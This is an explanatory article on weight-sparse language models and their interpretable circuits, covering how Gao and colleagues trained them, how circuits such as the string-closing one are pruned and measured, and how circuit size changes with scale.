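# Scaling weight-sparse language models while keeping their circuits interpretable

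## What are weight-sparse language models and their circuits?

In a weight-sparse language model, most of the weights are exactly zero. Weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that almost every weight is nonzero and each part acts on thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small weight-sparse models on Python code and traced some of the models' behaviours, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, to a handful of connections that fit in one diagram. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

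Research on weight-sparse language models is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Developers choose how a network is trained, but the training process sets its weights, and nobody writes down what each weight is for. Weight-sparse training is a way to produce a network whose weights a person can understand. So far it has worked on very small models, and it is unclear how much larger the models can get before it stops working.

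### Weights, neurons and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each entry is a residual channel, and most of Gao and colleagues' models have 2,048 of them. The list starts out as the token's embedding, a learned set of values for that token. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A final weight matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into scores for the next token.

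Each layer has two blocks. One of them, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, consists of neurons and handles each position separately. If the residual channels hold the values h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, a neuron computes

a = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b)

where the w's are its incoming weights, b is a constant (the bias) and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The result a is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a, multiplied by an outgoing weight, to each residual channel. If an incoming weight is zero, the neuron ignores that channel, and if an outgoing weight is zero, it leaves that channel alone.

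The other block, attention, moves information between positions. It contains several heads, and each head computes three short lists of numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. The entries in these lists are called channels. To update a position, the head multiplies that position's query, channel by channel, with the key at the same position and at each earlier one, and sums the products into a score for each key. A softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The head then averages the values according to these shares and writes the result into the residual stream.

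### Why dense models are hard to read

In dense language models, a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. Because of polysemantic neurons, studying a dense model by noting what each neuron responds to mostly fails.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several. For example, a network with two channels can represent two concepts by giving each its own channel. It can fit a third if the three concepts take directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. To read off how strongly a concept is present, the network projects the two channel values onto that concept's direction. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the three projections are 1, −½ and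 −½. The first is right and the other two are errors, but a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes them. The network can therefore represent three concepts in two channels with little error, as long as the concepts seldom occur together.

Superposition makes a network hard to interpret because each channel carries part of several concepts, each concept is spread across several channels, and nearly every weight takes part in many computations at once. Gao and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis as the idea that a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled sparse network. It is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point to evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

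### The bet on sparse weights

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explores the idea of a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

If a concept is spread across fifty residual channels, a neuron needs fifty nonzero incoming weights to respond to all of it, or fifty nonzero outgoing weights to produce it. Every weight in a dense model can be nonzero, but a sparse model has a fixed number of nonzero weights (training keeps the largest and sets the rest to zero), so using fifty for one neuron leaves fifty fewer for the rest of the model. Training therefore favours keeping a concept in one channel and using no more neurons for it than necessary. The model also needs more neurons and channels to hold concepts that no longer share them.

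Weight sparsity separates concepts imperfectly. In the circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several neurons and channels that also served other tasks, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) provides independent support for the approach at the level of single weights.

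Most earlier work looked for interpretable units in dense models that had already been trained. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a dense model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one concept. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary but predicts a component's output from its input, so it can stand in for the computation itself. Both methods only approximate the original model. Barez and colleagues note that circuits built on transcoders may cover only part of a model's mechanism, because the transcoders approximate the MLP blocks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested how closely each method recovered the neurons of a small children's-story model, which were already interpretable. They matched each neuron's output vector with the closest one that each method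 had learned. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder. A weight-sparse model doesn't need this kind of approximation because its circuits consist of its own weights.

Korznikov and colleagues' model has sparse activations, which limit how much of the network is in use for a particular input. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in an MLP block can be active at a given token, but each neuron keeps a full set of connections. Weight sparsity instead limits which connections exist at all. Activation sparsity evidently makes single neurons easier to interpret. Given only a written description of a neuron, a language model could correctly predict whether a passage would activate it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Gao and colleagues also use mild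 activation sparsity, allowing about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero, in addition to their much stricter limit on weights.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are dense in Gao and colleagues' terms, because almost all the weights inside each of their sub-networks, or experts, are nonzero. These models can seem sparse because they send each token through only a few of their many experts, which saves computation.

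### Nodes, edges and circuits

A circuit is a set of nodes, with the edges between them, claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Many studies use whole attention heads or MLP blocks as nodes, which can hide a great deal. Gao and colleagues use the smallest units available. Each node is one neuron, one attention channel (query, key or value), or one read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The simplest circuit in an MLP block, a single neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges. There is no edge between a write to a channel and a later read of the same channel, because no weight connects them.

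The researchers test whether a node matters by mean ablation, which fixes the node at its average activation over the pretraining data so that it carries no information about the current text. The alternative, zero ablation, fixes the node at zero, which can itself disrupt the network if the node's activation is normally far from zero.

Researchers use mean ablation to check a proposed circuit in two ways. The circuit is sufficient if the model still does the task after they ablate everything outside it, and necessary if the model fails when they ablate only the circuit. An automated search, which they call pruning, looks for the smallest sufficient set of nodes. The paper's first author, leogao (2025), adds in the forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the circuits are global, so one circuit covers the whole task and does not change from prompt to prompt.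 A circuit can pass these checks and still be misleading, and a replication posted on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that some are.

### The circuit that closes strings

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark but must close with the same one. In Gao and colleagues' version of the task, the prompt contains a string that opens with `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')` to close it. Each two-character pair is a single token. The model has to carry one fact, the type of the opening quote, from the start of the string to its end.

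The embeddings use one residual channel for the single quote and another for the double quote. Two neurons in the layer 0 MLP read both channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either opening token, and the other is a quote-type classifier, which is positive for `("` and negative for `('`. Each neuron writes its result to a separate residual channel.

The circuit's next step is a single attention head in layer 10. Its key comes from the quote detector, so it is large at the opening quote, and its value comes from the quote-type classifier. The query at the final token is a positive constant, regardless of the text. Multiplying the query by the key therefore gives a high score at the opening quote, so the softmax concentrates attention there and the head copies the value from that position to the final token. This value is positive for a double quote and negative for a single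 one. The head writes it to one last residual channel, and the unembedding turns it into a higher score for the matching closing token.

Gao and colleagues count 12 nodes and 9 edges. The parts just described add up to the same totals, provided that the constant query comes from a bias and so needs no incoming edge:

| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading in |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: reads of the two quote channels | 2 | 0 |
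| Layer 0: detector and classifier neurons | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 0: writes of their results | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 10: reads of those results | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 10: query, key and value channels | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 10: write to the output channel | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

The embedding and unembedding stay out of the count, since nodes exist only inside the attention and MLP blocks.

Treating the query as constant is a simplification, which the researchers tested by replacing the query with a fixed number across all the pretraining data. The loss (the model's average prediction error) rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant thus preserves more than four-fifths of what the query contributes, even on text unrelated to the task. Outside the task, the head's writes to the output channel were positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside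 single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere.

This is one of the cleanest results. Gao and colleagues say that they picked the output channel as an example and that other nodes are less tidy. They chose the three circuits they studied closely for their apparent simplicity. Each took a researcher roughly a day, including time spent removing leftover nodes by hand. The string circuit's components also have other roles in the network. Its two neurons, query-key channel and value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

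### Two ways of counting parameters

We need two numbers to describe the size of a weight-sparse model, but only one for a dense model. The total parameter count includes all weights and biases, and the nonzero parameter count, written L0, excludes those that are zero. The model's density is the nonzero count divided by the total, and it is about one in a thousand in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

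The total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights can change independently. For example, 1,000 neurons that read from 1,000 residual channels have a million possible weights. If 10,000 of them are nonzero, the density is 1% and each neuron has ten incoming connections on average. Doubling the number of neurons and channels while keeping 10,000 nonzero weights gives four million possible weights, a density of 0.25%, and an average of five connections per neuron. The larger model has simpler neurons and more possible places for its connections. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their models in this way, the loss fell and the circuits shrank. When they held the total fixed and allowed more nonzero weights, the loss fell but the circuits grew.

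Gao and colleagues write in their preprint's abstract that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters "while preserving interpretability remains a challenge", and the same sentence appears in the ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the forum post, leogao says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment how the method would reach bigger circuits, since a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve a lot more than two neurons and two attention channels.

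Gao and colleagues are unsure whether people could understand the circuits of more capable models. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect the circuits for complex behaviour in these models to be extremely large, perhaps too large to understand without automated help. They also allow for the worse possibility that capable models do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

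## How is a weight-sparse language model trained?

A weight-sparse model is trained like a dense one, with one operation added to every step. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An optimiser then adjusts all the weights to lower the loss. Before moving on to the next batch, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries (in magnitude) of each weight matrix to zero. They make the embedding, the unembedding and the biases sparse as well.

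### One training step

Training computes a gradient for every weight, including those that are currently zero. A weight's gradient is its input activation multiplied by an error signal from the neuron it feeds into, and a zero weight does not make either factor zero. The gradient can therefore indicate that a missing connection would be useful. Computing the full gradient for a mostly empty matrix is one reason training takes so much compute.

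The optimiser is AdamW, a standard choice for language models. For each weight w it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out a correction that matters only in the first steps, it replaces w with

w − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + λw )

where η is the learning rate. The term λw pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and ε keeps the division from blowing up when the gradients are tiny. Gao and colleagues set both λ and ε to 0.1.

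Take a matrix with two neurons that read three residual channels, and suppose that only three of its six weights may be nonzero. The learning rate is 0.1, and each gradient g has been steady for a while, so that m equals g and √v equals its size. One step then goes as follows:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After AdamW | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, channel 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.445 | 0.445 |
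| Neuron 1, channel 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Neuron 1, channel 3 | −0.06 | −0.1 | −0.009 | 0 |
| Neuron 2, channel 1 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.020 | 0 |
| Neuron 2, channel 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Neuron 2, channel 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.050 | 0 |

After the AdamW update, only one of the six weights is close to zero. The training step then keeps the three weights with the largest magnitudes and sets the other three to zero. Neuron 1 has gained a connection to channel 2, where the weight was zero before the step, and lost its connection to channel 3.

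The size of ε affects which connections return. Optimisers usually run with a tiny ε, such as 0.00000001, so any steady gradient moves its weight by about the full learning rate. All three zero weights in the example would then have moved by the same amount, 0.1. With ε at 0.1, a weaker gradient produces a smaller step, so the connection with the strongest gradient returns.

Neuron 2's weight for channel 3 reached −0.05 and was set back to zero. AdamW keeps its running averages for that weight, but the weight starts from zero again at the next step. To become a connection, a zeroed weight must therefore exceed the smallest remaining weight in magnitude in a single step, and an AdamW step can't be much larger than the learning rate. Once all the remaining weights are well above that size, the set of connections stops changing. Gao and colleagues believe their method could be made to explore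 different sets of connections more efficiently.

### From dense to sparse

At the start of training the weights are random, so keeping only the largest would amount to choosing connections almost by chance. Gao and colleagues begin with a dense model instead and lower the number of weights they keep in a straight line over the first half of training. If a matrix has N weights and is to end with K, then after a fraction p of training, for p up to one half, the number kept is

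N − (N − K) · 2p

If a matrix starts with a million nonzero weights and ends with a thousand, this schedule leaves about 500,000 a quarter of the way through training. After 49% of training, about 21,000 remain, and the matrix loses 20,000 of those, or about 95%, in the next 1%. For their largest and sparsest models, the researchers found it better to spread this process, called annealing, over 80% of training.

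The learning rate depends on L0, the number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need higher learning rates, so they multiply an ordinary schedule, which rises briefly and then declines, by 1/√L0. If each nonzero weight moves by about η, the update vector has a length of about η√L0, and the extra factor holds this length steady as L0 falls. In the example, the factor grows more than fourfold between 49% and 50% of training. The learning rate rises sharply to a peak at the halfway point and then falls, so the researchers call the schedule a sharkfin. Without it, they got no benefit from annealing.

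It is less clear how much the slow anneal itself contributes. The same paper reports that annealing over a large part of training helped substantially, but also that schedules that became sparse within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. A bug also makes this harder to judge. In many runs, the weight matrices followed the intended schedule, but the embedding, unembedding and biases went from dense to sparse over a fairly small number of steps midway through training. Fixing this seemed to make the models very slightly worse in both loss and interpretability, so the researchers left the bug in.

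High learning rates can make training unstable. To guard against this, Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate from zero over the first 1% of training, a warm-up they call critical at the higher rates. They also clip the gradient, which they found essential. If the root mean square of the gradient's entries (the square root of their average square) is above 1, they shrink all the entries by the same factor to bring the root mean square down to 1.

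The last training rule keeps neurons from losing all their connections. Zeroing by size alone can leave a neuron with no inputs or no outputs, which makes it useless. The researchers therefore don't zero a value if that would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. In the example above, a minimum of two would have kept the −0.05, since neuron 2 had only one other connection. At a density of one in a thousand, a neuron in a model with 2,048 residual channels has on average about two incoming and two outgoing weights, so a minimum of four probably preserves many connections that would otherwise be zeroed.

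Gao and colleagues aren't sure they would use this rule again, because it raises the loss and its effect on interpretability is unclear. They also suspect that it keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic than the working parts of the model are. In their activation-sparse model, Korznikov and colleagues instead check every 1,000 steps for neurons that are active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens and give them new random weights. Gao and colleagues also consider better ways of reinitialising neurons a promising improvement.

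### Changes to the transformer

The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Several changes make zeros more meaningful or reserve the sparse weights for computations worth studying.

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of all the channels and then divides by their standard deviation. If four channels hold 0, 0, 0 and 4, LayerNorm turns them into roughly −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so the three zero channels become nonzero. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square and gives 0, 0, 0 and 2. RMSNorm also has a learned multiplier for each channel. The researchers can fold these multipliers into the weights that read the channels without changing the nonzero parameter count, because a zero weight stays zero when multiplied.

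The mild activation sparsity comes from a function called AbsTopK, which keeps the values furthest from zero, usually 512 of 2,048 residual channels, and sets the others to zero. It is applied to each block's input and output, to the queries, keys and values separately, and to the MLP neurons. AbsTopK keeps strongly negative values, which the string-closing circuit relies on to signal a single quote. Korznikov and colleagues' model instead discards negative activations before selecting the largest. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helps and too much hurts. Weight sparsity alone also produces some activation sparsity. In models with fewer nonzero weights, a few large values account for more of the activity in the final residual stream.

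Most experiments use small attention heads, with 16 channels each. If the heads split the 2,048 residual channels evenly, as is usual, each layer has 128 heads. Small heads seemed to the researchers to be monosemantic more often, though they run less efficiently on the hardware.

Some of the models also have attention sinks. In ordinary attention a head's shares must add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to copy something. A sink is a learned number b, one for each head, that enters the denominator of the softmax. The share of the key with score s₁ becomes

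e^s₁ / ( e^b + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … )

Suppose that b is 4 and there are two keys. If both scores are 0, each key gets about 2% of the attention, instead of the 50% it would get in ordinary attention. If one score rises to 8, that key gets 98%. The head can therefore output almost nothing until there is something to copy. Gao and colleagues report that attention circuits are cleaner with sinks and that the loss changes little.

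The researchers add a bigram table to the model and deliberately keep it dense. The table is a matrix with a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible next token. The model looks up the row for the latest token and adds it to the final scores. Much of next-token prediction depends only on the current token, and without the table, a sparse model would have to use some of its few nonzero weights to memorise which tokens usually follow which. The table lowers the loss and does little harm to interpretability, because each entry has an obvious meaning. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The smallest nonzero parameter counts in the paper are 0.9 million, so those counts evidently exclude the table.

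Most of the models have no positional embeddings, which normally encode each token's position in the text. Leaving them out hardly affected the loss. In some earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues supplied positions through extra channels that the model could read but not write to, and found that this made activity inside attention heads sparser and easier to interpret.

The evidence for these choices is uneven. The researchers tested many of them one at a time by measuring loss on narrower models, with 256, 512 or 1,024 residual channels, and retuned the learning rate for each. The claims about cleaner circuits and more monosemantic heads rest more on experience with the models.

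### Settings and training data

A typical model in the preprint has these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 8 |
| Residual channels | 2,048 |
| Longest text the model can read | 256 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 2,048 tokens |
| Channels per attention head | 16 |
| Activations kept by AbsTopK | 1 in 4 |
| Averaging rates for m and v in AdamW | 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Annealing | first 50% of training |

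Gao and colleagues present these settings as a general rule, because they varied them slightly across many experiments run at different times. For instance, the model with the string-closing circuit must have more than eight layers, since the circuit uses an attention head in layer 10. This variation also makes results from different plots hard to compare.

The training data is Python code written by GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to the full range of Python. The idea of using simple data comes from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories simple enough for very small models to learn. Gao and colleagues hoped that simple code would bring out interesting circuits in small models, but they did not test whether the mixture helps, and they trained some of the smaller models on the simple part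 alone. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

The recipe also works on English. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates it almost exactly on a corpus called SimpleStories, and its sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. Its public code covers both training and pruning. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides a ready-to-run version of the original model behind the bracket-counting and variable-tracking results, and points to the weights of the other original models.

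### Other ways to make weights sparse

Another approach is to add a penalty for nonzero weights to the loss and let the optimiser find the balance. The difficulty is that a count has no useful gradient: changing a weight from 0.3 to 0.29 leaves the number of nonzero weights as it was. Louizos and colleagues solved this in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2018) by multiplying each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 that has a real chance of being exactly 0. A learned parameter sets that chance, and it can change smoothly. Training then minimises

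prediction loss + c · (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

where pᵢ is the probability that the i-th gate is above zero. The sum is the expected number of nonzero weights, and a larger c makes the model sparser.

Gao and colleagues compared this method with their own on a toy language-modelling task, after two modifications. They started the gate parameters at varied values, whereas the original method starts them all at about the same value. They also stopped the penalty from falling below a fixed minimum, because under strong pressure the model often switched off all its weights and could learn nothing more. At every level of sparsity, the penalty still gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights. Gale, Elsen and Hooker had reached a similar result for machine translation in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Selection by size also makes sparsity easier to study because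 the researcher sets the number of nonzero weights directly, while with a penalty that number depends on how training responds to c.

Most parts of the algorithm are older than its use for interpretability. In *To Prune, or Not to Prune* (2017), Zhu and Gupta compressed networks by gradually making them sparse during training. In *Rigging the Lottery* (2021), Evci and colleagues kept a network sparse throughout training by periodically removing small weights and reviving zero weights with large gradients. Gao and colleagues describe that method as similar to theirs, with a slightly different rule for which weights to remove. *Top-KAST*, by Jayakumar and colleagues (2021), also uses only the largest weights but stores the values of the others. With that method, the −0.05 in the example could have kept growing in size from step to step while unused, until it was large enough to replace a weaker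 connection.

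## How is a circuit found, and how is its size measured?

A trained weight-sparse model still has millions of connections, and most are irrelevant to any one behaviour. To find the relevant ones, Gao and colleagues define a task, search for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform it, and count the edges between those nodes. They use the average count over 20 tasks as their main measure of how interpretable a model is.

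### The 20 tasks

The researchers wrote the 20 tasks by hand. In each one, the model reads some Python code and chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark, and the table lists three others.

| What the model has to work out | The two possible next tokens |
|---|---|
| Whether a loop is a `for` loop or a `while` loop | `in` or `:` |
| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
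| Whether a list is flat or nested inside another list | `]` or `]]` |

In the loop task, the deciding word is usually only a token or two back. In the variable task, the model may have to look further back, because many lines can separate the line that creates the variable from the line that uses it. In the list task, the model has to track how many brackets are open.

Prompts come in pairs, with one prompt for each answer, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right half the time. In the variable task, the two prompts are identical except that one contains a line such as `current = set()` and the other `current = ""`.

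The researchers also had to fit the tasks to the model's vocabulary. They chose sets and strings partly because of how the code for them splits into tokens. The list task works because `],` is a single token. The model would normally predict that token when another row follows, so a lone `]` is unlikely to mean the end of a row in the middle of a nested list.

### How well a circuit has to perform

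The smallest possible circuit is an empty one, so a circuit's size means little unless we also know how well it performs. Gao and colleagues usually require a task loss of 0.15. The loss on a single prompt is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct token, and the task loss is the average over prompts. A circuit that gives the correct token the same probability every time therefore needs

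p = e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86

or 86%. Giving each of the two tokens a probability of one half would result in a loss of 0.69.

A circuit can also reach the target loss while performing unevenly across prompts. If it assigns the correct token a probability of 99% on nine prompts out of ten and 25% on the tenth, its average loss is again about 0.15, even though it assigns the wrong token a higher probability on the tenth.

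### Searching for the nodes

A typical model in the paper has about 180,000 nodes, assuming four MLP neurons for each residual channel, as in GPT-2. That is too many to test every subset, so the researchers leave the model's weights unchanged and use gradient descent to learn which nodes to keep.

Each node i has a mask parameter τᵢ, a number between −1 and 1. A step function turns it into a gate mᵢ, which is 1 if τᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The node's activation xᵢ then becomes

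mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is its average activation. An open gate leaves the node unchanged, and a closed one mean-ablates it. The search looks for mask parameters that minimise

task loss + c · (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …)

The sum is the number of nodes in the circuit, and c is the penalty for each node. The tuning described below starts with c = 0.0001, where a circuit of 100 nodes adds 0.01 to the total.

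Gradient descent can't minimise this directly, because a step function, like a count of nonzero weights, has no useful gradient. The researchers keep the step function when they run the model, but when they compute gradients they replace its slope with that of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. Writing s(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the approximate gradient for a mask parameter is

(∂L/∂mᵢ + c) · s(τᵢ/T) · (1 − s(τᵢ/T)) / T

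where L is the task loss and T sets the width of the curve. With T at 1, its starting value, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at the threshold and about 0.20 at either end of the allowed range. Every node therefore keeps receiving a usable signal.

The first bracket determines whether a mask parameter rises or falls. Suppose c is 0.0001 and, by the gradient's estimate, keeping a node lowers the task loss by 0.00004. The bracket is then −0.00004 + 0.0001 = 0.00006, which is positive, so the optimiser lowers the mask parameter and the node eventually leaves the circuit. If keeping the node lowered the loss by 0.003 instead, the bracket would be negative and the mask parameter would rise. The same calculation applies to nodes whose gates are closed, so a node can return if the estimated reduction in loss from including it comes to exceed c.

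The mask parameters start as random numbers close to 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01 before tuning. Nearly all the gates are therefore open at first, and the search removes nodes from the full model.

### Meeting the target

The search weighs loss against size, so it usually won't end at exactly the target loss of 0.15. The researchers then use bisection to find the smallest number of nodes that meets the target, presumably ranking the nodes by their mask parameters. If 1,000 nodes are enough, they can try 500, then 250 if 500 are enough or 750 if not. Finding the cutoff among 1,000 candidates takes about ten trials. Gao and colleagues report that this cutoff is sometimes far from the number of nodes the search ended with.

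Pruned models also tend to be badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities are too high or too low even when they prefer the right token. The researchers correct this by fitting a scale and a shift for the model's final scores. For example, if only two tokens matter and the correct one scores 0.5 higher, its probability is 62% and the loss is 0.47. Multiplying the scores by four widens the gap to 2, which raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.13. The circuit then meets the target without more nodes. Scaling can't fix a circuit that often prefers the wrong token, because it also raises the wrong token's probability in those cases. The researchers say it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

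The outcome of a search depends heavily on its settings, which include the penalty c, the learning rate and the width of the sigmoid. Gao and colleagues tune them separately for each combination of model and task with an automatic tuner called CARBS. It runs 32 rounds of eight searches and uses the results of each round to choose the settings for the next. Finding one circuit therefore takes 256 searches, and covering a model's 20 tasks takes 5,120. The first rounds generally find poor circuits, but the circuits get much better towards the end.

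Circuit size is therefore an upper limit. A search that finds a 500-edge circuit proves that 500 edges are enough for the task, but a better search might find 200. If larger models are harder to search, their circuits could look bigger than they need to be. The amount of tuning has also varied between experiments. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the notes accompanying the released code, lists one set of pruning runs with 768 tuning iterations and another with 256, both using the published algorithm. The two sets also differ in batch size and score scaling, so they don't isolate the effect of tuning. (OpenAI labels the notes as AI-generated and lightly edited.)

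### Averaging over tasks

Once the search has chosen the nodes, the edges follow automatically: every nonzero weight between two of the chosen nodes counts. The researchers then combine the 20 edge counts into a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the n-th root. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, it is

(10 × 100 × 1,000)^(1/3) = 100

whereas the ordinary arithmetic mean is 370. The largest circuit accounts for 90% of the arithmetic mean. In the geometric mean, halving any one of the three circuits has the same effect, whatever its size.

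Using the geometric mean keeps one difficult task from dominating the average, but it also makes a very large circuit easy to miss. If the largest circuit in the example grew from 1,000 edges to 8,000, the arithmetic mean would rise to about 2,700, while the geometric mean would rise only to 200.

### Sixteen times smaller than in a dense model

Gao and colleagues tested whether weight sparsity makes circuits smaller by comparing a sparse model with a dense model of the same pretraining loss. Without matched losses, a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply because it had learned less. They pruned both models on every task to a range of target losses, from about 0.5 down to about 0.002, where a circuit gives the correct token a probability of about 99.8%. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given target loss. In both models, more accurate circuits needed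 more edges.

The factor of 16 is a geometric mean over tasks and comes from a single pair of models. It would be the same if circuits were 4 times smaller on half the tasks and 64 times smaller on the other half.

Some of the sparse model's advantage comes from measuring circuit size in edges. Suppose a circuit contains 30 channel reads and 30 neurons, all in the same MLP block. In a dense model, nearly every read has a nonzero weight to every neuron, so there are about 900 edges. If only one in ten of those weights is nonzero in a sparse model, the same number of nodes has 90 edges. Fewer edges do make a circuit easier to follow, but a 16-fold difference in edges doesn't mean the sparse model uses 16 times fewer nodes.

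The replication in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* counted nodes instead of edges, on three English tasks. In two of them, the model had to choose a pronoun: "he" or "she" to match a name, or "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both. The third task was to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop. Only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits on that task, and the reduction was smaller than on the pronoun tasks. The sparse models' advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, though it varies with the task.

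Gao and colleagues also compared their search with attribution, a quicker method that uses gradients to estimate how much each node affects the task loss and keeps the highest-ranked nodes. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss. One likely reason is that attribution rates each node while the rest of the model is still in place. If two neurons supply the same information, removing either one changes little, so both rank low even though the circuit needs one of them. The researchers also tried pruning with the random gates that Louizos and colleagues used to train sparse networks, but could not improve on their own method.

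### What circuit size leaves out

Circuit size is measured only on the behaviours that the researchers chose to test, so a model could have compact circuits for all 20 tasks and large, complicated ones for everything else. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. The tasks are also deliberately simple, so a low average circuit size provides little evidence about behaviours that combine many steps.

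The search removes nodes, but a circuit's size is measured in edges. If two nodes are in a circuit, the weight between them counts even if the task doesn't depend on it. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal, but they pruned nodes because it was computationally simpler. They also regret giving queries and keys separate masks. Queries and keys usually work in pairs, so each pair generally takes up two nodes, and the search has to find that both belong in the circuit.

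The ablation method also affects the measured circuit size. In the replication, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than the mean ablation used in the original paper. The circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had around 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. The replication's author switched to zero ablation early on because it gave smaller circuits, but later concluded that mean ablation might have reflected the model more faithfully.

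Even after tuning, the search keeps some nodes that hardly affect the task. Gao and colleagues removed these by hand from the three circuits they studied closely. The string-closing circuit has only 9 edges, whereas the averages they plot for their sparse models are in the hundreds or thousands. The manual cleanup and the choice of tasks that looked simple probably each account for part of this gap.

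The researchers simplified the bracket-counting circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges by omitting 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 MLP neurons in layer 7, which required rescaling two activations elsewhere in the circuit. They justified this by testing whether the omitted parts were redundant. In one test, they replaced what layer 3 writes to an important residual channel with a linear function of what layer 2 writes there. The pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer 3 write to zero, so layer 3 was mostly amplifying a signal already present. The researchers caution that rescaling is a powerful intervention that can hide superposition in the model if applied freely.

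## What happens to circuits as the model grows?

Adding nonzero weights to a weight-sparse model lowers its loss but enlarges its circuits. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed lowers the loss and shrinks the circuits. Gao and colleagues measured these effects by varying L0 and the total parameter count separately.

### The frontier

The models have 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 or 14.8 million nonzero parameters. Their total parameter counts range from 7.4 million to 1.9 billion in fourfold steps. All the models have the same number of layers, so each step doubles the width, which is the number of residual channels.

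The main plot shows each model's pretraining loss against its circuit size. The circuits have roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, and the losses range from about 0.9 to 1.3 nats per token. At a loss of 0.9, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 41% (geometric mean over tokens), compared with about 27% at a loss of 1.3.

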